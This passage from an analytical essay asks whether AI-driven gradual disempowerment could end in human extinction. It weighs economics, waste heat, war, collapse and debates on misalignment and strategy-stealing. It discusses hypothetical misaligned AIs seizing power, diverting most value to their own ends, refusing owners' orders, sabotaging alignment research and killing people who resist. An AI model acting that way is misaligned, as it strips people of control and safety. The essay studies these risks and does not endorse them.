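Whether output could grow at 30% a year for 41 years is also doubtful, since it would end up about 47,000 times larger. If energy use grew at the same rate, after about 35 years it would exceed the energy in all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The economy would therefore have to use far less energy per unit of output, expand into space, or slow down. Korinek and Stiglitz say that AI might remove one resource limit after another, for example by harvesting energy beyond the Earth. If land remained the limit, growth would depend on how quickly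 technology could increase the output from each piece of land.

A slowdown could be the most dangerous time. If growth fell to 5% a year while the share and the price kept changing as in the first row, people would lose about 24% of what they could buy each year and be down to a tenth of the original amount in under nine years. People's share might also fall more slowly, though, because the rapid growth of AI businesses would be one cause of its fall. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the 2025 paper, expects a similar order of events. He told 80,000 Hours that people might enjoy a long period of cheap luxury, and that the frightening phase would come after the economy had doubled enough times for a basic resource such as land or power to become scarce again.

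The formula describes people as a whole, so it doesn't show who would starve first. Suppose 100 people each need one unit of necessities to survive, and together they can afford 1,000. On average, each can afford ten times what they need. But if ten of them have 950 of those units between them, the other 90 have about 0.56 each and starve, even though the average is unchanged.

People with neither property nor a government able to support them would be most at risk. Many of them live in poor countries, which have usually caught up by importing machinery and know-how that make their workers more productive. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would end this way of catching up. A poor country might also have few AI profits to tax. Hundreds of millions of people could therefore be in danger long before the average person was.

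### What survival costs

The usual objection is that keeping people alive takes few resources. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, roughly what an old-fashioned light bulb uses. For eight billion people, that comes to 0.8 terawatts, or about 4% of the roughly 20 terawatts the world uses.

Feeding people requires much more energy if you count the electricity that farmland could generate instead. Farming takes up about 48 million square kilometres, more than a third of the world's land. Solar farms yielding 5 watts per square metre would generate about 240 terawatts on that area, some 300 times the energy in everyone's food. The gap is so large partly because plants turn very little sunlight into something people can eat, and because much of the land feeds animals. A buyer who wanted the land for electricity would see growing wheat on it as very wasteful.

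People could live on far less land, though. They could eat fewer animal products, and factories might one day make food directly from electricity. If factories converted electricity into food energy at 10% efficiency, feeding everyone would take 8 terawatts, which the same solar farms could supply from about 3% of today's farmland. Nobody makes food this way on anything near that scale yet, but an economy advanced enough to have a use for all the farmland probably could, if anyone paid for it. People also need water, shelter, medicine and a tolerable climate, and environmental damage could make all of these more expensive.

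Greenblatt has argued that a tiny fraction of an advanced economy's resources would be enough to keep people alive. Even the first row of the table, the most pessimistic, supports him. Over the 41 years, the price of necessities rises about 50-fold and output about 47,000-fold, so the share of output needed to keep the same number of people alive falls to about 1/940 of what it was. If that share started at 5% of the world's output, it would end at about 0.005%. People might starve because they could no longer pay for necessities themselves, but somebody else could save them all with a tiny share of output.

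Growth would not make it easier to keep people alive if the price of necessities rose as fast as output. This could happen if land and energy limited everything the economy produced, since further growth might then make them more expensive. Even then, keeping people alive would take no larger a share of output than it does now. Rising prices therefore explain why people might need help, but not why nobody would give it.

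### Living off property

People might not need anyone's generosity if they could keep what they own. Retired people already live this way. Most do no paid work, but they have savings, homes and pensions, which the law protects whether or not their owners are useful.

Fast growth could make even modest savings enough to live on. If someone invested $10,000 at 20% a year, they would have about $383,000 after 20 years. Even if the price of necessities rose 10% a year, that would buy nearly six times as much of them as the original $10,000 did. But this helps only people who have something to invest and can live on something else while it grows. In the online discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one participant said that only 7% of American tax returns include any rental income, and that most of those people could not live on their rents alone.

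Even people with savings may miss the best investments. Trammell's example is xAI, an AI company that the sultan of Oman could invest in directly but an ordinary American could not invest in through a retirement account. Duvenaud made the same complaint in August 2025, when most large AI companies were still private. Companies can sell shares to the public later, but by then early investors may already have taken much of the gain.

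In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that people could keep their position by owning capital, even if they owned all of it at the start. Millidge compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the wealth and controlled the government, so they should have been able to buy up the new factories and railways. Within a century or two they had become minor figures, in many countries peacefully.

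Landowners didn't understand the form that new wealth took, and most of it went to new firms. Many of these firms grew from small loans and needed little of the landowners' money. Millidge thinks investors would have the same difficulty with AI. They can't invest in everything, because index funds leave out most young companies, and the people who run a business usually know far more about it than its shareholders do. To capture every gain, owners of capital would have to charge each borrower or tenant exactly what the capital was worth to that person or firm. They can't do this when nobody knows which ventures will succeed, so others keep part of the value, invest it and grow.

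This leakage compounds with each round of growth. If the original owners captured 99% of the new wealth each time, their share would halve after about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real figure is probably below 50%, which would leave them with less than 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth would make each round shorter.

The comparison with the aristocrats explains how owners can fall behind better than it explains how people could starve. The aristocrats lost their share to other people, whereas humanity as a whole would lose its share only if AI systems kept the gains for themselves. Millidge sees little economic reason to build AI systems that independent, although he thinks they could appear by mistake or by slowly gaining autonomy. The aristocrats also didn't starve. Duvenaud, who makes the same comparison, believes they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms.

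Millidge expects living standards to rise for a long time, and thinks governments would probably pass on part of the surplus to people who no longer work. He doesn't claim that people would eventually die out. Their long-run survival would depend on how fiercely AI systems competed with one another and how much they wanted the resources people use. AI systems might find it easier to expand elsewhere than to fight people for energy or price them out of it.

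A more serious problem with living off property is that people might lose it. If thieves empty the bank accounts of a nurse and a pensioner, the nurse struggles until the next payday, but the pensioner, who can't go back to work, may have nothing to live on. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that everyone would be in the pensioner's position once their labour had no value, because people who lost their capital would have no obvious way to earn it back. Even a 1% chance each year of losing everything to fraud, war or confiscation would add up to about a 63% chance over a century.

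Property already depends on courts and police, and most pensions survive that dependence. But today a pensioner who loses everything can turn to working relatives, or to a government that collects taxes from millions of workers. If nobody worked, those relatives and governments would also depend on property or on taxes from AI, so the loss from a single mistake or theft could more plausibly become permanent. Such losses still wouldn't kill everyone unless most people lost their property and nobody replaced it.

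Korinek and Stiglitz propose a law to stop people from selling the share of scarce resources they start out owning, so that they could keep using them however high the price rose. A family that grew its food on its own land would eat just as well if the land became a thousand times more valuable. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation" in an economy run by AI. For energy, which people use up, they suggest permanent rights to a regular supply, or an income that rises with the price of energy. In the formula, people's income would rise whenever *p* did, so they could always afford the same necessities.

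The ban on selling is necessary because people would be tempted to sell. They may be less patient than AI systems, which could offer more for the land because they would earn more from it. A reservation would also have to include people who own no land now, and somebody would have to enforce it. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their proposal assumes very intelligent AI systems would not use their abilities to overturn people's property rights.

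### Whether anyone would pay

Duvenaud gives a reason why people might lose protection even if it cost little. In his example, a community of ten or a hundred "legacy humans" has opted out of the economy and lives comfortably on an acre of land. The same land and sunlight could run millions of virtual beings, which the rest of society might regard as more sympathetic or morally superior. Society might then come to see the community as "criminally decadent".

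This answers the objection that survival takes few resources in a way that the simpler economic argument can't. Even if people used only 0.005% of the world's resources, that could still be an enormous amount, and someone who thought only about its other uses might object to wasting it on humans. A rich country today can easily afford to leave a city-centre park empty, but people still propose building flats on it.

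Duvenaud thinks ordinary taxes could force people off their land without anyone seizing it. Some people already defend property taxes because they encourage older owners to leave houses larger than they need. Suppose a family pays a tax on its land equal to 10% of its income. If the land's value and the tax rise by 10% a year while the family's income rises by 5%, the tax will take the whole income after about 50 years. The family would have to sell, but its land would by then be worth more than 100 times its original value.

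Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, objected that the Earth is tiny compared with the resources in space. Even if half of its surface were very valuable, AI systems could give it up and lose almost nothing relative to everything else they might use. He also thought powerful groups would probably have agreed on how to divide the Earth by the time the solar system was being settled, because fighting over it would be so destructive.

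Duvenaud asked who would make the agreement with humans. A single world authority could set aside land for them and protect it. Without one, somebody living next to the last human settlement would eventually want more room and care little about the space available near another star. This is a good reply to the claim that space makes the Earth worthless, because distant resources don't make nearby land free. It is weaker as a prediction that people would die, since the neighbour could buy the land, and could take it by force only if everyone else allowed it.

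Duvenaud admits most of this. He told 80,000 Hours that there are many reasons to think societies might go on respecting property rights, and that keeping people alive would be very cheap. He said their dispossession was "definitely not a foregone conclusion" and called this one of the vaguer parts of the story. He also had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't go on collecting some small rent forever. He thinks they would be in a very vulnerable position, which is an easier claim to defend.

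A low cost of survival also means that very few rich owners would need to care. If keeping everyone alive took 0.005% of the world's output, a single owner who received that share could pay for all of humanity. For people to die out, every owner that rich would have to refuse, or somebody would have to stop the ones who were willing. Duvenaud suggests that they might be stopped if the parts of society most committed to growth came to treat special protection for humans as a form of prejudice, and it became illegal in practice to argue for it. In that case people would starve however cheap food was, because those in power had forbidden anyone to feed them.

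## Could industry, war or social collapse kill everyone?

Several accounts of how AI might end humanity rely on causes such as poisoned air, deadly heat or war. These would affect even a family that grew its own food, had no debts and could ignore the price of bread.

### An economy without customers

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who co-founded a healthcare company, calls his scenario "extinction by industrial dehumanization". *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) distinguishes the machine economy, made up of industries that build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, from the human economy, which serves people but not machines through industries such as farming, health care and education. Critch expects the machine economy to automate until it can run without people as either workers or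 customers, while the human economy shrinks. People then die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He gives this a 50% chance and expects the last survivors to die in the 2040s.

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already described how such an economy might form. In their story, software that advises managers gradually takes over the managers' jobs, and competition spreads automation to almost every company. Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they work faster than people can. Eventually a group of them can supply all its own needs. Mines supply factories, factories make robots, and robots work the mines. Critch and Russell call this a "production web".

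The web sells cheap goods to everyone at first, and living standards rise. The harm comes later, when the web no longer depends on human customers. Critch and Russell compare it to an algal bloom, which feeds on sunlight and nutrients and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. The companies still have human boards, but the directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them happy. By the time this becomes clear, people rely on the web for their basic needs. If they shut it down, they face decades of hardship and possibly famine. If they don't, they end up fighting the companies, or die before they can organise a defence.

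A closed loop of this kind removes one reason to look after people without creating a reason to hurt them. The danger depends on how large the side effects become and whether anyone can limit them. Critch and Russell list farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen among the resources the web might use up, and these differ a great deal.

Running out of oxygen is the least plausible of the three. Burning all the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up only about 0.3% of the oxygen in the air. Drinking water could run short in many places, but removing the salt from enough seawater to give eight billion people three litres a day would take only about 3.5 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. Running out of farmland is the most plausible, for the reasons Korinek and Stiglitz gave. But shortages of land and water kill people only if nobody pays for a substitute,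 so the objection to high prices also applies to depletion.

Pollution is harder to dismiss, because a company can poison the air without having to outbid anyone for it. Law is the main check on pollution, and governments pass such laws partly because voters and workers need clean air. If people lost their influence, the laws could lapse while the factories multiplied. Pollution is therefore one of the clearest ways lost influence could kill people. But it is rarely equally bad everywhere, and people can filter air and water. A poison that killed most of the population might still leave survivors in remote places or sealed buildings.

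Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, combine pollution and lost farmland in one scenario. Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work, and eventually outnumber human voters. In more and more regions, solar panels for machines bring in more money than crops. Some areas also become toxic to people but not to machines. People protest, but they have no economic or political power left, and the machines kill those who turn violent. Most of the rest die within a few years after farming ends.

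This is close to the story Roger asked for, since nobody sets out to exterminate humanity and no dictator is left in charge. But it depends on robots getting the rights that Roger expects societies to withhold. It also ends slightly short of extinction, with the deaths of "most remaining humans", whereas Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of "all or almost all humans".

### People who accept extinction

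Most owners and officials presumably want to go on living, so Critch has to explain why they would let this happen. He attributes it to what he calls successionism, the acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some successionists dislike humanity, some think of AI as humanity's children, and others care more about their own goals. After talking with hundreds of colleagues, Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with human extinction. He expects a similar share of people in general to tolerate the change and gain power from it, until AI systems replace them too.

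His estimate comes from personal conversations, not a survey. Even if it is right, people who say that humanity deserves to be replaced may behave differently when their own children are short of food. One commenter on Critch's post pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. For the successionists to win, the machine economy would have to make them richer than everyone else and keep them richer after people began dying.

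Another participant doubted that industry would have time to kill anyone, because technology capable of replacing every human industry could probably kill people much faster in other ways. Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within a decade, but his forecast for industrial dehumanization runs to 2050. He also said that if people first lost control of an AI system and it then built the machine economy, he would count the loss of control as the cause. His remaining scenario is one in which AI systems obey their users and some of those users don't mind if everyone dies. Successionism therefore supplies the step missing from the production web scenario by adding people who want or accept the catastrophe.

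### Waste heat

Heat is the industrial danger that is easiest to calculate. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it first moves a car or runs a computer. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), a study of how long a planet could stay habitable as its energy use grew, puts world consumption in 2022 at about 180,000 terawatt-hours. That is an average of about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, a figure the paper also calculates. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat hardly affects the global climate today.

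This would change if energy use kept growing. At 100 times today's use, waste heat would have the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, about 4 watts per square metre. At about 6,000 times today's use, it would match the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which averages about 240 watts per square metre.

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Added heat, in watts per square metre | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
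|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 6.6 | 4 | 233 | 18 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 40 | 349 | 26 |
| 6,000 times | 12.6 | 240 | 439 | 33 |

To find the resulting temperature, Balbi and Lingam use the fact that the Earth has to radiate away as much energy as it receives. The energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. If *T* is today's average of about 288 kelvin (15°C), *Q* the added heat and *A* the absorbed sunlight, the warming is

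*T* × [(1 + *Q*/*A*)^(1/4) − 1].

At 1,000 times today's energy use, the formula gives about 11°C of warming, probably enough to make much of the tropics deadly to anyone without cooling. At 6,000 times, the average temperature would reach about 69°C. The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. For 4 watts per square metre, roughly the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, it gives only 1.2°C, while climate scientists usually expect about 3°C. The oceans would delay the warming, by decades if growth were fast.

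Long before industry boiled the oceans, as Greenblatt imagines, its waste heat would kill anyone without shelter. Even if waste heat equal to all the sunlight Earth absorbs went into the water, the oceans would take roughly a thousand years to boil away.

Balbi and Lingam find that energy growth of around 1% a year could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. The arithmetic is sound, but growth would have to continue for the whole period. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that heat from human activity could rival the Sun's in less than 200 years. Energy use was then growing by about 5% a year, but has since grown at less than half that rate.

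The amount of heat added also depends heavily on the energy source. Coal, oil, gas and nuclear power release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Wind, water and tidal power add almost none, because they use energy that would have become heat anyway. Solar panels on the ground add some, since they are usually darker than what they cover. If the ground reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels 10%, the extra heat is at least 22% of the power they collect. Solar power beamed down from satellites would add its full amount, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

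Not every fast-growing economy could overheat the planet. At 100 times today's energy use, proven fossil fuel reserves would last less than a year, and solar farms yielding 5 watts per square metre would need more than twice the Earth's land area. An economy using that much energy would have to run mainly on nuclear power, probably fusion, or on energy from space. If the energy were collected in space, it might be easier to put the factories there too, and their heat would never reach the Earth.

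The owners of machines would also have reasons to keep the planet cool, since computers are harder to run in hot air. But computers tolerate much hotter and damper air than people can, so industry could kill unprotected people before the heat became a serious problem for the machines.

Even a society with full control over its institutions would eventually reach these limits if its energy use kept growing, though it would have every reason to stop in time. Lost influence matters because the people who would insist on stopping might no longer be able to. Severe enough waste heat would make even remote villages and self-sufficient farms unlivable, so it could kill everyone.

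### The price of protection

Waste heat is a stronger case for the proponents than hunger, because one rich owner could feed everyone but nobody could cool the planet alone. If a thousand equally large companies produced all the waste heat, a company that shut down completely would cut the total by only 0.1%. Protecting the climate therefore requires a limit that binds all of them.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt considers such a limit in a scenario worse for people than gradual disempowerment, where misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power. If the AIs had no reason to keep people alive, he expects industrial growth would kill everyone as a by-product. But he thinks protecting people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and that they would very likely give up less than a billionth of the resources they could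 eventually reach. An earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* also includes a guess that keeping the Earth livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year.

A very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough. Greenblatt thinks AIs would probably have one, though it might save only some people. AIs that cared very little might wreck the biosphere and keep humans alive in a shelter, so he gives separate chances for mass death and extinction. If misaligned AIs took over, he thinks industrial expansion would have about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people, including about a 15% chance of killing everyone. These figures are guesses, and they don't apply directly to a world where AI systems obey their users. Protection should be more likely in that world because the users want to live.

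Greenblatt names three situations in which a slight preference would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to wait even a month, they might never get round to such a small task, or several of them might be in an industrial race they couldn't agree to slow down. The race is the closest to gradual disempowerment. A delay that would barely affect the whole economy could ruin a company that paused alone, if its rivals were growing fast enough. If they were growing by 30% a year, a company that paused for a month would fall only about 2% behind, but if they were doubling every month, it would end up half their size.

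An agreement that made everyone pause together would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone, and the rivals would have a vast future to divide between them. It therefore seems more likely than not that capable AI systems, or people advised by them, would reach one. Proponents can reply that countries today struggle to agree to cut carbon emissions even though the cost is modest. But emissions have continued partly because most of the people in charge expect to survive the consequences, and owners who expected the heat to kill them would have a much stronger reason to agree.

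In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between. He doubts that people would die passively while industry heated the planet. He expects them to fight back, and either win or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He also thinks societies limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, after which deaths rise sharply. If he is right, mass death would be stronger evidence of coming extinction than Greenblatt supposes. But in his account an AI kills people deliberately, and gradual disempowerment doesn't need such an enemy and may never produce one.

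### War

Critch and Tsimerman also describe how war between states could cause extinction. Automation makes each country more self-sufficient, so countries trade less and have less to lose from fighting. Armies replace soldiers with drones, and because battles move too quickly for people to direct, leaders program the drones with rules for when to retaliate. They tighten these rules to look tough in negotiations. One small incursion triggers a counterattack, which triggers further retaliation, and the fighting spreads. Leaders who want to stop the war would look weak at home if they did, and the machines can go on fighting as the population dies.

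Lost influence could make such a war more likely because trade would no longer give governments much reason to keep the peace, and soldiers could no longer refuse to fight. But states came close to nuclear war in the twentieth century, when they still needed their people's labour. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review of possible causes, lists nuclear weapons and environmental damage among the threats people already face, alongside AI. A forecast of gradual disempowerment can therefore count only the risk of war that lost influence adds.

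It is also hard for a war to kill everyone. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. They concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, as Michael Vermeer, who led the study, reported in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A few thousand people might be enough to revive the species.

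They did consider disease a plausible cause of extinction. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached. AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move, even to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

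Vermeer says none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society collapsed. Gradual disempowerment would meet some of these conditions. AI would already run the factories and could operate without people, and it might have little need to hide from a public that could no longer interfere. But the process wouldn't supply the goal, so RAND's conclusion counts against the view that disempowerment will end in extinction even if no AI or person wants it.

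The gases may be an exception. Vermeer imagines an AI secretly producing them while evading international monitoring. But in an economy hundreds of times larger than today's, with nobody enforcing environmental law, companies indifferent to the harm might release that much in their ordinary waste. This would be one of the quickest physical routes from lost influence to extinction, and it would require far less than 6,000 times today's energy use. But it would also be cheap to prevent, since companies could capture the gases or use different ones.

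The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, criticised RAND for asking how AI could kill everyone in one campaign. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), it points out that conquerors rarely need to kill most of their opponents. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. It argues that an AI already in control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. This is a fair criticism of RAND's optimism about AI takeover, but it gives less support to the claim that gradual disempowerment ends in extinction, because a ruler with unlimited time would still need a motive to kill everyone.

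### Collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an accumulative hypothesis in which AI causes many smaller harms that gradually weaken society, until a triggering event brings a collapse from which it can't recover. Each harm might be manageable alone, but together they reduce society's ability to repair the damage, so the collapse requires neither a killer nor a single lethal cause.

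Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and hackers can attack through household devices. Governments watch their citizens constantly. AI has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Financial markets crash, hospitals and communications fail, and people riot. Nobody trusts official information enough to cooperate, governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

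Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now so interconnected that a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be final. Covid-19 reached nearly every country and killed well under 1% of people. People who rely little on these connections, such as farmers who grow most of their own food, would also be least affected if they failed. Kasirzadeh claims that civilisation might never recover, which could be an existential catastrophe even if millions of people survived, but she doesn't describe how those survivors would die.

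Her story is also less closely related to gradual disempowerment than it first appears. Most of the old jobs still exist in it, and people could suffer such a collapse while economies and governments still depended on them. It also conflicts with Critch's account, where people die because the machine economy works so well without them. A blackout across three continents would stop the mines and robot factories too. If AI systems failed for long enough, employers and governments would need human labour again, and the survivors might recover some of their lost influence.

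Whether many people lived that long would depend on how much they had forgotten. Critch and Russell mention ants that feed on acacia trees and eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect the trees. After several generations of automated farming, few people might know how to grow food by hand, or have the seeds, tools and animals to do it. Gradual disempowerment could then make a collapse far deadlier than it would be today. But the collapse could cause extinction only if no community anywhere could still feed itself.

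## Would everyone lose power, or would some people or misaligned AIs hold it?

In Critch's industrial scenario, people die because some of the powerful accept extinction, and in Levin's, an AI exterminates the people who fight back. Both stories leave someone or something in command at the end. Critics of gradual disempowerment suspect that every convincing version does too. If so, the deaths would come from misaligned AI or a small group of rulers, and researchers were studying both dangers well before 2025.

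Tom Davidson gives the most detailed version of this objection. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he says he has heard no account of gradual disempowerment that meets all three of these conditions: it doesn't depend on misaligned AI, all humans lose power rather than most of them, and it is about as plausible as a seizure of power by AI systems or by people using them. He still thinks the concept is useful for studying those two risks.

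### Davidson's case

Davidson accepts that wages will disappear, but machines will still earn profits for the people who own them. AI systems could displace these owners only if they earned money and kept it, and he doubts that they could save much even if the law allowed them to earn wages. Suppose an AI agent charges $1.00 an hour and its computer costs 90 cents an hour to run. The 10-cent margin is a reason to run more copies, and competition among them would remove nearly all of it. A government could also tax whatever the AIs had left at more than 50% and give the money to people.

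A defender of the paper replied that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition reduces their margins too. Some companies earn more than their costs for years because they are large or have many users, and they invest the difference. The defender added that an organisation run by AI could blur the line between business spending and spending on what the AIs themselves want. If it kept booking new data centres as expenses, it might never show a profit to tax or to share with its owners. Davidson found this possibility interesting. It would separate owning a company from benefiting from it, but shareholders could presumably order their AI managers to pay a dividend. If the managers refused, they would be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

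Davidson argues that people with money will decide which culture sells, even if AI produces all of it. People who fall for harmful products will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish. Jan Kulveit, the 2025 paper's first author, replied that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money, which influence right-wing debate in the United States and the views of some very rich readers. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that make the culture. This only partly answers Kulveit, because shareholders can profit from a company's clickbait without choosing how it affects anyone's beliefs, including their own.

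Davidson is most sceptical that everyone would lose power over the state. He thinks a few countries and AI companies will probably dominate, and that a few dozen people control them. He can't see how Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and the heads of the AI companies would all end up with nothing if their AI systems were aligned. They would have good advice, and the group would be small enough to make a deal. They would also face one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. In the worst case, he says, they could sit in bunkers while their AI delegates competed, then come out and control whatever the delegates had won.

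This leaves a middle case, in which AI systems neither seek power nor serve people well. Davidson calls it distinct and worth some thought, and compares it to an earlier story by Paul Christiano in which humanity goes "out with a whimper" because AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. But he suspects the middle case would not last, because society could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If they were good enough to make progress, they would build better-aligned successors, which would make more progress. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

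He allows for two exceptions. The AIs might care only about their own rewards, and so neither help with the problem nor hide it. Or people might learn how to align AI with human interests and then choose not to.

Davidson also tried to write the strongest story he could for the other side. In this story, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their systems for particular customers. To keep up, people have to use AIs that divert more than 99% of the value they produce to the AIs' own ends and return the rest to their owners. People come to believe that this is fine, or that it isn't happening. Most of the universe's resources end up wasted by human standards, but nobody has to die. Davidson found the story coherent but unlikely. He thought deaths would be harder to explain, because people who expected to die would try much harder to stop the process.

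### What counts as misaligned

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit said that gradual disempowerment doesn't require misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agreed that the convincing versions of it do depend on misalignment if an aligned AI is one that carries out what humanity as a whole would want after learning more and thinking for longer.

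The AI that replaces the accountants easily meets the ordinary standard, but it may still fail the demanding one if humanity, on reflection, would not have chosen an economy that doesn't need accountants or anyone else.

Davidson replied that if AI met even the ordinary standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Another participant pointed out that AI this well aligned would presumably not seek power either, so both worries should shrink. Davidson agreed and said he had meant to compare gradual disempowerment in a world with such AI to takeover in a world without it. The comparison therefore depends partly on how likely alignment is to fail. Someone confident that it will succeed has less reason to rank takeover far above gradual disempowerment.

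David Manheim, who also studies AI risk, came to a similar conclusion in the discussion of the 2025 paper. He first argued that people have long been losing influence to bureaucracies and corporations without AI. Kulveit replied with the argument from implicit alignment, that those organisations still depend on human staff and AI would end that dependence.

Manheim accepted that removing the last people from decisions would be new. But he argued that this last step, by definition, requires AI systems whose goals don't match human ones. He therefore considered it a traditional failure of alignment, or of corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The slow process would only lead up to that failure. He also thought that keeping people involved in decisions, as the paper proposes, would do little good if powerful, misaligned AI systems ran everything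 else.

Whether Manheim is right by definition depends on what counts as misaligned. If the word covers any arrangement that harms people against their will, every disaster of this kind involves misalignment, but that definition doesn't help an engineer work out what to fix. If it means that an AI disobeys the person or organisation it works for, Manheim isn't right by definition, because an obedient AI can harm people who are not its users. His point is stronger as a claim about the end of the process. If AI systems still obey somebody, that person can order them to stop, so a further argument is needed to show why nobody would.

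### Copying the winner

The reason to expect that somebody would keep control is the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. In its general form, the assumption is that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy a rival uses to gain influence, and so keep roughly the share they started with. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, stated it for a contest between people and an unaligned AI. In his version, whatever the AI does to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much influence, which they can use for whatever they later decide they want.

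For example, suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and 99 groups of people, each with an aligned AI, control 1% each. If every group copies the unaligned AI's strategy, no one has an advantage, and each can expect to finish with about 1% of the total, which leaves humanity with about 99%.

People may not try as hard as the AI to gain influence, because they also want to enjoy the present. Christiano considers a case in which the AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and puts all of it into gaining influence, while people put in only a tenth of their 99%. The AI's 1 part then competes with 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 parts, so it ends up with 1 ÷ 10.9, or about 9%. Its share has grown ninefold, but people still hold most of the world's resources. He thinks the AI would gain this kind of advantage only once.

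Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about alignment, raised several objections in the discussion of *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He argued that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. He also argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will compete less well than one with no user to obey, and that people may be unable to copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand.

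Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to understand the strategy and can just tell the AI to acquire resources and keep the user in control of them. But he conceded that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time". They would be leaving the contest by choice, and no amount of copying by others would recover those resources.

Greenblatt's case against the 2025 paper rests on the same idea. He doesn't mind if AI systems make all the decisions, because he thinks what matters is who ultimately spends the profits. A shareholder can let an AI run the company as ruthlessly as any competitor and still decide what to do with the money. He accepts that the copying might fail because alignment turns out to be technically hard. He has also heard other reasons, but none seemed very lethal to him.

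People can't copy every strategy an AI could use, though, because they have bodies. An AI that doesn't need people could threaten to release a deadly virus and lose nothing by carrying out the threat, while a group of people who did the same might die. This is one reason the assumption is safer as a prediction about shares of wealth than about who survives. It also implies only that people can keep their starting share, so someone who starts with nothing could still have nothing after copying every winning strategy.

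### The race between two teams

David Krueger, another co-author of the 2025 paper, answered Greenblatt by describing a contest between group A, which wants only power, and group B, which also insists that its people stay in charge. Greenblatt accepted the general approach but changed the model to measure how much B's caution puts it at a disadvantage.

In his version, A and B are AI companies, and everyone else, including the government, does nothing. A's leaders want only AI systems descended from their own to have power. B's leaders want to maximize the resources that people at B can expect to control. Neither company knows which is ahead. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months ahead of A to three months behind.

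If alignment is already solved, B's AI can do everything A's AI does, use a tiny fraction of the resources to keep B's people alive, and let them decide how the resources are ultimately used. B then wins almost half the time.

If it isn't solved, Greenblatt supposes that B spends an extra month on safety and that this gives it a 50% chance of success. B can now win the race only if it started more than one month ahead. Its lead can fall anywhere in a range of six months, and only two of those months, from one to three ahead, are good enough. Its chance of winning with its people in charge is therefore

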